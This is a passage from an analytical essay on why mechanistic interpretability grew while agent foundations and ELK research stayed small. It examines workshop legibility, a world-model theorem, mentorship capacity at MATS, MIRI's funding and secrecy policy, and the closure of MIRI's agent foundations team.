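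The two groups have since partly merged, mostly under the younger group's name. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this to the younger group's energy and resources, which gave NLP researchers a reason to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra was a panellist at the first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024. In the other direction, one of the 28 full papers in BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 is a benchmark for sparse autoencoders.

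Strictly, "mechanistic interpretability" means research that finds the causes of a network's output in its internal computation. Many researchers now use the term for any study of a model's internals, and some use it for all interpretability of language models. So part of the growth in papers that use the term comes from relabelling.

### Whether legibility came before growth

Mechanistic interpretability had its founding papers, tutorials and Nanda's list of 200 problems before most of its research went through peer review. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, the post announcing the workshop, calls the event "a lagging indicator" of the field's academic legitimacy. The early recruits evidently joined without the prospect of a conference paper.

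The larger expansion came later, around when the newcomers began to publish regularly at conferences. The timing is only weak evidence that publishing caused the expansion, because language models became famous in the same years.

The history of the NLP community helps separate legibility from the other causes. That community had a popular workshop by 2018 and a conference track by 2020, so its results were legible well before the circuits researchers started submitting theirs. Yet Saphra and Wiegreffe credit those researchers with interpretability's sudden popularity, so legibility alone was clearly not enough to make it popular. Legibility more likely let the field expand beyond people who already worried about advanced AI, since a student who had never read LessWrong could join without risking her career.

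### What the workshops ask for

A workshop is usually a student's first chance to put a result in front of reviewers. The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024), held at ICML in Vienna, accepted 93 papers. The page for the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) puts the number of 2024 submissions at more than 140, so the acceptance rate was at most two-thirds. Main conferences accept a much smaller share. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track accepted about a quarter of its submissions. NeurIPS also tried out a track that year for position papers, which argue for a view, and it was much more selective than the main track.

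| Venue | Papers considered | Papers accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability workshop, ICML 2024 | More than 140 | 93 | At most 66% |
| Main track, NeurIPS 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| Position papers, NeurIPS 2025 | 496 | 40 | About 8% |

*Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's proposal for a third interpretability workshop, reports that the second attracted over 600 people at NeurIPS in San Diego in December 2025. The third was part of ICML 2026 in Seoul, which accepted 44 of 247 workshop proposals. Submission and acceptance counts for the 2025 and 2026 workshops don't seem to be public, so we can't tell from these workshops whether it has become harder to get a paper in.

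The workshop's rules suited beginners. In 2024 a submission could be as short as four pages, and the organisers welcomed negative results, software, tutorials and clear explanations of other people's ideas. Reviewers didn't see the authors' names. The workshop was also *non-archival*, so an author could present a paper there and still publish it at a conference later. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2026) invited work "at any stage" on the same terms. A workshop paper probably counts for less with a hiring committee than a conference paper, but a student can get one accepted in her first year and improve it afterwards.

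In August 2025 the organisers also found new reviewers by asking for help from people who had written a paper on the subject (Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, 2025). Newcomers who publish can then review the work of later newcomers. This is one way the recruitment rate b, from the earlier model of critical mass, could rise with the size of a field.

### Who writes the safety papers

If legibility lets people join a field without special support, many of its papers should come from authors with no connection to the organisations and funders that built it. The conference count by subject checked this for AI safety as a whole. It used a list of safety organisations, mentoring programmes and funders, and counted a paper as linked if any of them appeared as an author's affiliation or in the acknowledgements.

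The compilers found a link in 150 of the 954 safety papers they examined for 2026 (16%), compared with 5 of 9 for 2019 and roughly a third for 2019 to 2025 as a whole. They estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations, which would not change these shares much.

The published totals don't separate interpretability from other safety research, but they allow a rough lower bound on the share of interpretability papers with no detected link. Interpretability makes up 28% of the safety papers over all years. If the share was the same in 2026, about 270 of the 954 papers were on interpretability. Even if all 150 linked papers were among them, more than 40% of the interpretability papers would have no detected link. The true figure is probably much higher, since some of the linked papers were almost certainly on other kinds of safety research.

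This is good evidence that researchers outside the founding circle now do work that counts as safety, but weaker evidence that anybody recruited them. Some would have studied language models anyway, and the classification may include their papers because the subject has moved towards safety. Either way, the special support that started these fields does not seem to fund most of the papers. Agent foundations has far fewer papers at these conferences, but its subject matter does not necessarily keep them out.

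### A theorem about agents that reviewers accepted

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), published at ICML, proves a theorem about whether an agent capable enough to achieve many different goals must have learned how its environment works. All four authors worked at Google DeepMind.

An environment has a set of states and a set of actions. If the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s′* with some probability. A *world model* is an estimate of these probabilities. The agent is a rule that chooses an action based on a goal and the history so far. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the largest number of sub-goals in any one sequence.

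Suppose that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The number δ is its failure rate, so δ = 0.1 means that it does at least 90% as well as a perfect agent. The theorem states that for n greater than 1, the agent's choices alone determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

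For example, when P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is off by at most about 0.11 if the agent can handle goals of depth 51, and by at most about 0.03 if it can handle goals of depth 501. An agent that achieves longer goals must therefore have learned a more accurate model, whatever its design and training.

The proof shows how to extract the estimate. For example, a robot might push a sticky door that opens with an unknown probability. An investigator gives it the either-or goal of pushing the door 100 times, returning to the same spot before each push, and having the door open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot's actions reveal which outcome it is pursuing.

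If the door opens 70% of the time, a perfect agent pursues "more than r" when r is 50 and "at most r" when r is 90. It switches at r = 70, the median number of successes. The investigator can learn the probability without testing the door by raising r from 0 to 100 and looking for the switch. A less competent agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise.

The theorem does not cover *myopic* agents, which care only about the immediate result of their next action. Richens and colleagues prove separately that such an agent can behave perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. They also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the model extracted from them still had a low average error. The error fell with depth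 at about the rate the theorem predicts.

Reviewers could judge this paper mostly for reasons unrelated to how deep its result is. The central claim can be stated as one formula and comes with a proof. The definitions come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards, so many reviewers at ICML already knew them. The question was also familiar. Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of the world, and engineers still disagree about whether to build world models into their agents.

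Richens and colleagues also had an earlier theorem to improve on, and doing so plays much the same role as getting a better score on a benchmark. The "good regulator theorem" of 1970 supposedly shows that anything able to control a system must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues explain that it proves much less, and they cite a 2021 post by John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, for further discussion. The theorem would count a controller as a model even if it took the same action in every state.

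Richens and Everitt (2024) had already published a related result at ICLR, in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They proved that any agent that keeps making good decisions when its environment changes in many different ways must have learned which things in the environment cause which others.

Other researchers have since built on both papers. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) cites them alongside a 2026 paper on world models by Harwood, Faustino and Altair. Altair leads Dovetail Research, one of the few organisations that specialise in agent foundations. Researchers from different communities can evidently extend a theorem stated in terms they know without first agreeing on why it matters.

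So agent foundations is not illegible by nature. These theorems hold for any agent that is capable enough, which is exactly the kind of generality MIRI wanted in 2014. They don't show that a typical student could do the same, since the people who proved them were already experienced researchers at a leading company. The harder work to publish is what comes before a theorem, when nobody yet knows which definition to use. *Embedded Agency* consists largely of arguments that the usual definitions fail. The natural conference outlet for such a paper would be a position track, and the one at NeurIPS accepted 40 papers in 2025. (NeurIPS attributes the low rate partly to its strategy for a pilot year, so it may not last.)

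### Drift towards publishable questions

Critics can accept all of this and still object that legibility changes what a field studies. A student who must publish will choose questions that reviewers reward. Her students will learn from her papers which questions count, and after a few academic generations the field may have replaced its original problem with an easier one. The 2024 interpretability workshop judged submissions on originality, technical strength and relevance to its topics. A paper can meet all of these reasonable criteria without helping anyone determine whether a future AI will be safe.

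The world-model theorem illustrates the danger. It assumes a finite environment, fixed probabilities and an agent that always sees the whole state. Like Alexei with his video game, that agent is outside its environment, so the theorem leaves out the difficulties Emmy faces as part of her own world. The theorem also has limited bearing on ELK, because the investigator has to state goals in terms of states he can already name, which rules out the hard case in ELK. Richens and colleagues nevertheless cite the 2021 report and hope their method will help people oversee agents that know more than they do.

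Interpretability is weaker evidence for the objection than it first appears. Anthropic published promising results with sparse autoencoders in 2023, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven follow-ups from 2024 alone. Much of that effort went into improving scores that turned out to be poor measures of usefulness, which looks like the drift that critics fear. But some of the leading teams, including Google DeepMind's, worked at AI companies and didn't need to impress academic hiring committees, so researchers can drift towards whatever they can measure even without pressure from reviewers.

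Peer review sometimes challenged the field's methods. The organisers of the 2024 workshop acknowledged the criticism that the field relied on "cherry-picked, toy tasks", and they asked for cases where its methods beat strong alternatives in a "fair fight". Two of the five papers that won prizes or honourable mentions examined problems with those methods. One tested whether proposed circuits meet the standards that researchers claim for them, and the other examined how experiments that alter a network can miss causes. Newcomers would also have avoided some trouble if they had met NLP reviewers earlier, because the NLP community had already learned the lesson about probes.

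The best reply to the objection is that the gaps in a published simplification are easy to see. Richens and colleagues stated in 2025 that they did not know what happens when an agent sees only part of its environment. Within eight months, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addressed that case. A series of such papers could in principle remove unrealistic assumptions one by one until the theorem applied to something like Emmy.

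That reply is only partly convincing. Partial observability is a standard topic in reinforcement learning, so reviewers already knew why somebody would want to add it. A student who next tried to model an agent that is smaller than its environment and has to predict itself would be working outside the standard topics, and without some of the familiar definitions that made the original paper easy to judge. If she instead picks whichever extension is easiest to publish, the chain of extensions may never reach the problem that agent foundations set out to solve. To choose well, she has to know what reviewers will accept and which assumptions matter, and few students can learn the latter from published papers alone.

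## Mentorship capacity

A student who can't learn from papers which assumptions matter has to learn it from someone who already knows. Mentorship capacity is the number of newcomers that a field's experienced researchers can bring to independent work in a year. A researcher counts as independent here if she can choose a worthwhile problem and carry the work through without a supervisor. Capacity is

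C = M × n × p / T,

where M is the number of mentors, n is the number of newcomers each one supervises at a time, p is the share of newcomers who become independent, and T is the number of years each spends with the mentor. For example, ten mentors with two newcomers each, half of whom become independent after two years, produce 10 × 2 × 0.5 / 2 = 5 independent researchers a year.

The recruitment rate b in the earlier growth model can't exceed mentorship capacity divided by the number of researchers in the field, at least for entrants who need a mentor. Some people teach themselves, probably more often in interpretability than in conceptual work.

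### From the ARENA exercises to a first paper

Early training in interpretability takes hardly any of a mentor's time. Nanda advises newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics before starting research, and he recommends the coding exercises from the ARENA training course for that month. Learners build a small transformer from scratch, practise reading a model's activations, and then run activation patching. They can check each step by running their code. Nanda then suggests two to four weeks of throwaway projects that take one to five days each, such as repeating a published experiment on a different model.

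Someone who gets this far can apply to MATS, a mentoring programme that groups trainees into streams under particular mentors. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, Nanda describes how his stream worked in the round that began in autumn 2025.

| Stage | Length | People | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | About 12 hours of research, 20 at most | Open to anyone | Investigate a problem of one's choice and write up the findings |
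| Exploration | 5 weeks, online | About 32 | Prepare part-time for three weeks, then do a two-week project in pairs |
| Research | 12 weeks, in Berkeley | About 8 | Write a paper in pairs, with a 90-minute meeting with Nanda each week |
| Extension (optional) | 3 to 12 months | Those who want to continue | Finish the paper and sometimes write another |

Applications closed at the end of August 2025 and the research phase ended in late March 2026, so a successful applicant could have a paper well under way within seven months of the deadline. Nanda reports that each of his recent trainees published a paper as joint first author at a leading machine learning conference. Five of the eight trainees in an earlier round had done almost no interpretability before.

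Competition for places is strong. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report in *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* that Nanda took 30 people into his training phase that winter and kept 10 for research. MATS had 429 applicants for that round. For summer 2026, it had 2,203 applicants and made offers to 126, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*.

By August 2025, Neel Nanda had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years and supervised more than 30 papers through MATS. He has now trained about 60 people, according to MATS's page on his stream. Seven of the first 50 were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, including Arthur Conmy, who leads a team under Nanda at Google DeepMind. Two more led teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Former trainee Joseph Bloom is the institute's Head of Model Transparency, according to MATS.

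Nanda advanced similarly fast. He told 80,000 Hours that his success was mostly luck, because someone who joins a tiny, fast-growing field can become one of its most experienced people very quickly. Such a field can produce new mentors within a few years.

These figures give most of the inputs for an estimate. Nanda takes about eight people into each research phase. Later in 2025, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025) advertised another round, again with about 32 exploration places, so he seems to run two rounds a year. That makes n = 8 and T = 0.5, or 16 trainees a year, which fits well with 50 in three years.

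The share who become independent is much less certain. The nine people in the posts that Nanda mentions are 18% of the 50, but he mentions only a few kinds of post. At the other extreme, *Apply to MATS 9.0* claims that 80% of all MATS alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that must include people who still rely on a supervisor. With an assumed p of 0.5,

C = 1 × 8 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 8 independent researchers a year,

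and the extremes give about 3 and 13. Some of these people would have become researchers without him. In winter 2023–24, 37% of MATS scholars expected that they would otherwise have spent those months on alignment research anyway, most of them without a mentor.

### What a mentor can judge in a weekly meeting

Meeting four pairs for 90 minutes each takes six hours a week, which is not much for eight people writing papers. Nanda's explanation is that trainees can do the coding and run the experiments themselves, which takes up most of the time, but they lack *research taste*, the judgement to choose a good problem, design a clean experiment and recognise a dead end. Taste takes years to acquire because feedback on it is poor, but someone who has it can use it in minutes.

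Suppose a pair reports that their probe detects harmful requests almost perfectly. The mentor asks what else differs between the harmful and the harmless examples. They look through the data and find, as Google DeepMind's team once did, that only the harmless examples contain questions. They fix the data, retrain the probe and bring the new score to the next meeting. The mentor needs only a minute to ask the question and doesn't have to know the answer, because the experiment will provide it.

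Suppose a trainee in agent foundations brings her mentor a new definition of an agent and a theorem about it. He might check the proof in an afternoon, but to judge the definition he may have to work out what it implies for the five-and-ten problem and several other problems. If he rejects it, she has to either follow his reasoning, which may rest on years of failed definitions, or take his word for it.

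Mentors' time is scarce in every field. Of the mentors Rocket and colleagues surveyed, 95% said that taking another scholar would have slowed their own projects. The median scholar reported two hours of contact with a mentor each week. To stretch this time, MATS employs research managers, who ask scholars how their projects are going and what is holding them up. The median mentor credited them with only four extra productive hours over the programme. Research managers can notice when a project has stalled, but they usually can't tell a theorist whether her definition is any good.

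### Fifteen months at the Alignment Research Center

David Matolcsi worked as a theoretical researcher at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. Soon after he arrived, he noticed that nobody had written down many of the key questions ARC was working on, so people thinking of applying knew little about its research. He volunteered to write public explanations, and ARC encouraged him.

He aimed to describe the plan in a way that would sound right to Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood it best. His drafts kept falling short, so he put the project off until he understood their thinking better, but he never reached that point. He published his account after leaving, when he realised that his memories were fading and his understanding would only get worse. He apologised for the delay, which he thought was a big part of why ARC had published so little about its plans, and warned that he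 had probably still misrepresented some of Christiano's and Xu's views.

One of Matolcsi's difficulties shows what sort of knowledge was missing. ARC wanted a mathematical explanation of why an AI succeeds at a task. If the AI uses a search engine, its success depends partly on what is on the internet, and no explanation drawn from the AI's weights could include all of it. ARC answered that the explanation need only contain as much as the AI knows. But ARC also insisted that it explain the AI's actual success, not just why the AI expected to succeed. Matolcsi never understood how the two requirements fitted together.

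Christiano and Xu may have known the answers to some of Matolcsi's questions without managing to pass them on. But a researcher who had returned to ARC replied to him in 2026 that ARC hadn't had a clear view in 2025 on another of the main problems he raised, and that its answers had since become less ambiguous and easier to prove wrong. So part of what Matolcsi was trying to learn did not exist yet. A newcomer in his position can hardly tell whether he has failed to understand an idea or nobody has finished working it out.

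Only two people could teach ARC's whole plan, and nobody else learned to, even after more than a year of working with them full-time. If either had left, ARC would have lost knowledge that nobody could look up. In mechanistic interpretability, Nanda's trainees don't depend on him in this way, because most of what they need is in published papers and code. Some of them have gone on to lead teams.

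Matolcsi's account is only one case. By the time he left ARC, he thought he understood its plan reasonably well but had become very sceptical of it, and that scepticism may have affected how he remembered his confusion. Still, he praised ARC's team and mostly blamed himself for the missing explanations.

### Training theorists at MIRI and MATS

Agent foundations researchers have tried to train newcomers too. MIRI ran research workshops in the 2010s and a summer fellowship that introduced people to its problems. It hired some participants, but nobody seems to have published what share of participants became independent theorists. MIRI's agent foundations team still had only ten people when it closed in 2024. That is a poor result if the aim was a self-sustaining field, though MIRI may have wanted a few exceptional colleagues instead.

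John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works on theory, tried to teach research skills directly through workshops for his stream at MATS. *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*, written by a participant, describes the workshops so that others could do the exercises on their own. The participant found the training very good, but guessed that Wentworth emphasised some skills more than other alignment researchers would. In summer 2023, Wentworth and Nanda both mentored for MATS, and both planned to keep only some of their trainees after an initial phase. So theorists had access to the same programme as interpretability researchers, including its funding, housing and staff.

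The later careers of Wentworth's trainees are mostly unrecorded. MATS gives one example, Thomas Larsen, who trained with Wentworth and with Nate Soares of MIRI. He then worked at MIRI before moving into policy, so he stayed in AI safety but left agent foundations. One career is very weak evidence about p, especially one that MATS chose to publicise. MATS also warns that its alumni survey is heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni.

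An estimate for conceptual work therefore has to rest mainly on assumptions.

| Input, for one mentor | Nanda's stream | Conceptual work |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers at a time (n) | 8, from the places he offers | 2, assumed |
| Share who become independent (p) | 0.5, assumed | 0.25, assumed |
| Years with the mentor (T) | 0.5, from two rounds a year | 2, assumed, since 15 months was not enough for Matolcsi |
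| Independent researchers a year | 8 | 0.25 |

The ratio is 32 to 1, but Nanda is far from typical. In winter 2023–24, MATS had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, or about three scholars per mentor. A mentor who took three people once a year would produce 1.5 independent researchers a year if p were still 0.5. By summer 2026, MATS had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors, which on the same assumptions gives 0.6 independent researchers a year per mentor. The conceptual figure could easily be too low by a factor of two, in which case an ordinary interpretability mentor would barely outperform a theorist.

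Most of the present difference in capacity comes from M, the number of mentors, because interpretability is already large. If half of the people on each field's staff list were mentors, then at these rates agent foundations, with eight staff, would gain one independent researcher a year, and interpretability, with 122, would gain between 37 and 92.

The difference in trainees per mentor still matters because it compounds. Three of Nanda's first 50 trainees, or 6%, were leading teams by 2025. If 6% of trainees in any field become mentors and each mentor trains three people a year, ten mentors become about 52 after ten years, ignoring departures. If each trains one a year, they become about 18. Two fields that start with the same small number of mentors could therefore end up with very different numbers, even if neither has an exceptional teacher like Nanda.

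### Rare talent or unwritten teaching materials

There are two possible reasons why a theorist would train fewer people. Few people may be able to do conceptual research at all, in which case p is low however good the teaching is. Or the teaching materials may never have been written, so each newcomer has to reconstruct the subject in conversation with someone senior, which keeps n small and T long.

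MATS's organisers hold the talent view about alignment research as a whole. *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* explains that they expect most of the programme's impact to come from a few of its most promising scholars, and would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one. One mentor that summer found no applicant good enough and took nobody. But this general view can't explain why interpretability grew and agent foundations didn't, unless conceptual work depends more heavily on exceptional people. Logical induction is some evidence that it does, since few people could have produced that result.

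Interpretability may have been easier to enter partly because its researchers wrote for beginners. Nanda and Smith published a guide to the prerequisites because they thought people "wildly overestimate" the skills required. Newcomers also had ARENA's exercises and Nanda's list of 200 problems. *Embedded Agency* is a good introduction to agent foundations, but it mostly describes unsolved problems. A learner would also need solved problems to practice on and a record of which definitions researchers tried and why they dropped them. Much of that seems to have been shared only in conversation.

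How much talent a subject requires also depends on how well people can teach it. Calculus once took a Newton or a Leibniz, but schools now teach it to teenagers, working from a finished theory. ARENA exercises similarly have right answers that somebody has already found. Nobody yet knows the right definition of an agent, so some of the missing materials may be impossible to write until the field makes more progress, as the reply to Matolcsi suggests.

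MATS's figures for summer 2026, with applicants separated by track, are some evidence about talent. After an initial screening, mentors ranked the applicants they were interested in, and MATS made offers to those near the top.

| Track | Applied | Ranked by at least one mentor | Received an offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 687 | 75 (10.9%) | 36 (5.2%) |
| Empirical | 1,683 | 147 (8.7%) | 107 (6.4%) |

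Plenty of people evidently want to do theory. Mentors were slightly more likely to rank a theory applicant than an empirical one, yet fewer than half of the ranked theory applicants received an offer, compared with almost three-quarters on the empirical track. This looks more like a shortage of places than of people worth teaching. The comparison is rough because applicants who chose several tracks were counted in each, regardless of which mentor took them. MATS's theory track also covers more than agent foundations. And a mentor who thinks someone is worth 12 weeks of training may still doubt that they will become an independent theorist.

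Screening can miss ability as well. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports on 14 of Nanda's trainees who had failed the programme's central screening. Mentors later ranked 57% of them, mostly through Nanda's separate process. His test may have picked up ability that the central screening missed, or a few weeks of training may have improved the trainees. Nearly all the evidence from selective programmes is ambiguous in this way, because they both select people and train them.

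A trial could separate the two explanations. Organisers would first write proper teaching materials for agent foundations, including solved exercises and a history of failed definitions. They would then take 80 applicants who had narrowly missed a place on a theory track, choose 40 at random to work through the materials, and leave the others to study as they normally would. Two years later, experienced theorists would judge whether each person was doing independent research, without knowing who had been in which group. If the materials raised the share doing independent research from 10% to 35%, the trial would have roughly a 75% chance of detecting the difference. If the two groups did equally well and a few people with the best initial test scores did nearly all the good work, the talent explanation would look much stronger.

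Such a trial would be slow, and the judges might not agree on what counts as good conceptual work. ARC could provide quicker evidence, since it thinks its plan is much clearer than it was in 2025. If new recruits can soon describe that plan in a way that sounds right to Christiano and Xu, Matolcsi was probably held back by missing or unfinished explanations. If equally capable recruits still can't do it after a year, better explanations were not enough, and it becomes harder to dismiss the view that the work requires rare talent.

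## Other causes of the gap, and theoretical fields that grew without experiments

Feedback, separable problems, legibility and mentorship all favour interpretability, but so do other factors. AI companies hire interpretability researchers, and language models arrived just as researchers in the field needed something new to study. MIRI stopped publishing most of its research in 2018 and closed its agent foundations team in 2024. Any of these other factors could have produced much of the gap even if the first four conditions made no difference. But a factor can explain the gap only if it differed between the programmes and was already having an effect before the gap appeared.

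### Money and jobs

According to Amodei, Anthropic's founders made interpretability central to the company from the start, so the company was paying Olah's team before the team had results on language models. Amodei also expects the research to make money. The law requires lenders to explain some mortgage decisions, so they can't use models that nobody can explain for those decisions. He wrote that Anthropic would seek a commercial advantage in industries that value explanations, and suggested that competitors who disliked this should invest more in interpretability themselves. He also advertised jobs for scientists and engineers, urged neuroscientists to consider changing fields, and mentioned that Anthropic was investing in interpretability startups.

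Agent foundations has nothing like this demand. Google DeepMind employed the people who proved the world-model theorem, but no AI company seems to recruit for agent foundations by name. Jobs let people stay in a field after their training, so the field can sustain itself at a smaller size.

Yet MIRI wasn't poor. ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page of data from the non-profit's tax filings, gives these totals:

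| Year | Revenue | Spending | At MIRI that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.1 million | $0.9 million | Agent foundations agenda |
| 2016 | $2.4 million | $1.8 million | *Logical Induction* |
| 2018 | $5.7 million | $3.7 million | Most research becomes private |
| 2020 | $7.8 million | $7.7 million | Alignment research starts to shrink |
| 2021 | $25.6 million | $6.8 million | Unusually large donations |
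| 2024 | $1.5 million | $6.5 million | Agent foundations team closes |

MIRI spent about $43 million from 2014 to 2023, not much less than investors put into the interpretability company Goodfire. But that total covers everything MIRI did, including administration, communications and an engineering programme it began in 2017. Much of the growth in spending probably went to that programme. MIRI wrote much of the programme's code in Haskell, and its best-paid employee from 2018 to 2021 was a well-known Haskell programmer.

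Even so, MIRI could have spent more on agent foundations if its leaders had wanted to. MIRI (2020) called its funding situation good that December and skipped its winter fundraiser. A year later it had net assets of $29.6 million, enough to cover more than four years of spending. And *Logical Induction* appeared in a year when the whole organisation spent less than $2 million. A shortage of money can't be the main reason the field's leading organisation produced so few new theorists.

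The number of employers probably mattered more than total funding. An interpretability researcher who loses a job can apply to several companies, but when MIRI closed its agent foundations team, its researchers had few places to go. Some former members tried to raise money through a new group called AFFINE, but it won only small grants, according to a comment under MIRI's June 2024 newsletter on LessWrong. Abram Demski, co-author of *Embedded Agency*, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski, 2024) that he had been out of work for over a month, had spent part of the year applying for grants and jobs, and had set up a page where readers could pay for his research directly.

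Company demand is therefore a serious rival cause, but it isn't fully independent of the four conditions. Anthropic's founders backed interpretability out of conviction, while later employers could look at what the field had found in real models. Fewer of them would probably have hired if the field had produced only definitions.

### Language models as research subjects

A student needs a language model's weights to study its internals. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, Meta gave researchers the weights of its first Llama models in early 2023, and Google released Gemma 2 in 2024. These releases gave interpretability researchers models that people cared about, at a time when the field had tutorials and tools ready for newcomers.

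Amodei dates the early era of mechanistic interpretability to 2014–2020, when researchers studied networks that classify images. Experiments on those networks were fast, and a researcher could explain a car detector without explaining the rest of the network. After about six years of quick feedback and separable problems, the field was still tiny, so those two conditions were not enough to make it large. Legibility and mentorship came later, so the slow start could equally mean that a field needs all four conditions or that language models caused most of the later growth.

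Timing can explain when interpretability took off, but not why the other programmes didn't, since the new models were available to everyone. Interpretability researchers could experiment on them at once, and researchers who relaxed ARC's standard could test simple versions of ELK, but someone working on the five-and-ten problem could do very little with GPT-2. Timing therefore seems to have mattered mostly through feedback, because the new models gave interpretability researchers far more to test.

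Language models may also have hurt agent foundations by making dangerous AI seem closer. Someone who expects it in five years would see little reason to work on a theory that needs twenty. In the growth model, the arrival of language models would have raised both the recruitment rate in interpretability and the departure rate in agent foundations. MIRI's leaders eventually gave a similar reason for closing its agent foundations team.

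### MIRI's decision to keep research private

In November 2018, Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, announced in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that MIRI would make most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the organisation unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

One concern was that the work might speed up dangerous AI. Soares compared two kinds of discovery. Interval arithmetic, which computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a result, makes software safer but not faster, so its inventor could share it freely. Probability theory doesn't recognise pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning that does. Soares couldn't tell in advance which kind MIRI's insights would resemble, and thought this called for long delays before publishing.

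Soares also thought secrecy would help MIRI's researchers think. They had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet worked out, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone had agreed to keep the discussion private. Soares thought few outsiders would gain much from MIRI's notes anyway, because the ideas were still at an early stage. He compared them to Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of notes on electricity, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations.

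He acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to attract and judge new researchers, get less feedback from outsiders, help other researchers less, and give donors less information for judging its work. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial and planned to offset some of the harm to hiring. He also wrote that MIRI was not trying to build a field, because many others were already doing so and its own strength was research.

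That makes the small size of agent foundations partly a choice. The policy's effect is harder to judge because it didn't cover everything. *Embedded Agency* was public, and MIRI's December 2020 newsletter highlighted two more pieces of published theory, Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's Infra-Bayesianism. Most of what MIRI hid was its engineering programme, which aimed at an alternative to gradient descent that people could understand from the ground up.

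By Soares's account, that programme had several qualities that help a field grow. Researchers tested their intuitions by building software and could repeat the process quickly. MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only with a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician, but this work could use good engineers from many backgrounds. Recruits also had less need to share MIRI's research taste, because the work made the next steps clearer. MIRI therefore kept private the part of its research that outsiders could have joined most easily.

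The programme didn't succeed in private either. Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that it had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. If his earlier description was accurate, the programme had ample funding, quick feedback and room for ordinary engineers, and these weren't enough to make it succeed. But Soares wrote that description while recruiting for the programme, and no outsider could check it.

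Demski disagreed with MIRI, his former employer, about the effect of secrecy. He accepted that some work should stay secret, roughly the kind that could make AI dangerously capable, but his impression was that secrecy had slowed MIRI's research significantly because secretive research lacks the feedback loops of public research. He also found it hard to see how secret results would ever help. As he remembered it, the idea at MIRI was that if the team came up with something good enough, "something would happen".

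Neither Soares nor Demski measured anything, and Soares was reporting on private retreats and predicting a net gain in speed. Demski had years of experience with the policy, though he wrote shortly after losing his job. His view fits better with how the programme ended, but one failure is weak evidence, since most ambitious research fails even when it is done openly.

Secrecy also came too late to explain how the gap began. MIRI published its agenda in 2014, worked mostly in the open for nearly four years, and ran workshops and a fellowship, but still recruited few people. Soares did complain in a footnote that AI had no venue for a result of the form "we used to be confused about X, and now we can say Y", partly because Y tends to sound obvious once stated. ARC is an even clearer counterexample to the secrecy explanation. It published the ELK problem at the outset and paid prizes to strangers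 who worked on it, but the group working on the worst-case problem stayed small.

### The closure of the agent foundations team

MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and turned to communications and policy in 2023, according to its funding update at the end of 2024. Harlan Stewart of its communications team wrote in an earlier newsletter that MIRI's leaders had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI research.

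MIRI (2024) announced in June that the agent foundations team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team, but AI was advancing so quickly that they no longer expected this kind of work to yield significant results in time. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a different focus, or making it an independent group that would raise its own money but use MIRI's legal and financial structure. They decided against both, though they praised the team's "stellar work".

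The closure clearly made the field smaller, but agent foundations had already gone ten years without growing. The field was also vulnerable, since it lost its main employer when two people at one organisation lost hope. Some supporters thought the split could be healthy, because the researchers could set their own agenda and approach donors who disliked MIRI's politics.

### Weaker ideas or harder problems

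Perhaps agent foundations and ELK stayed small because their ideas were weaker. Talented people avoid bad ideas, so a field that attracts few talented people may have less to offer.

The closure is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Soares and Yudkowsky knew the work better than almost anyone, but the reason MIRI gave was a lack of time, which would also be a reason to stop work on a correct theory that needed thirty more years. Other researchers have also borrowed from both programmes, for the experiments on ELK and for the world-model theorem.

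Interpretability has contributed little to safety so far, so that contribution can't explain the field's growth either. If fields grew in proportion to their progress on AI safety, the gap should be much smaller than ten to one.

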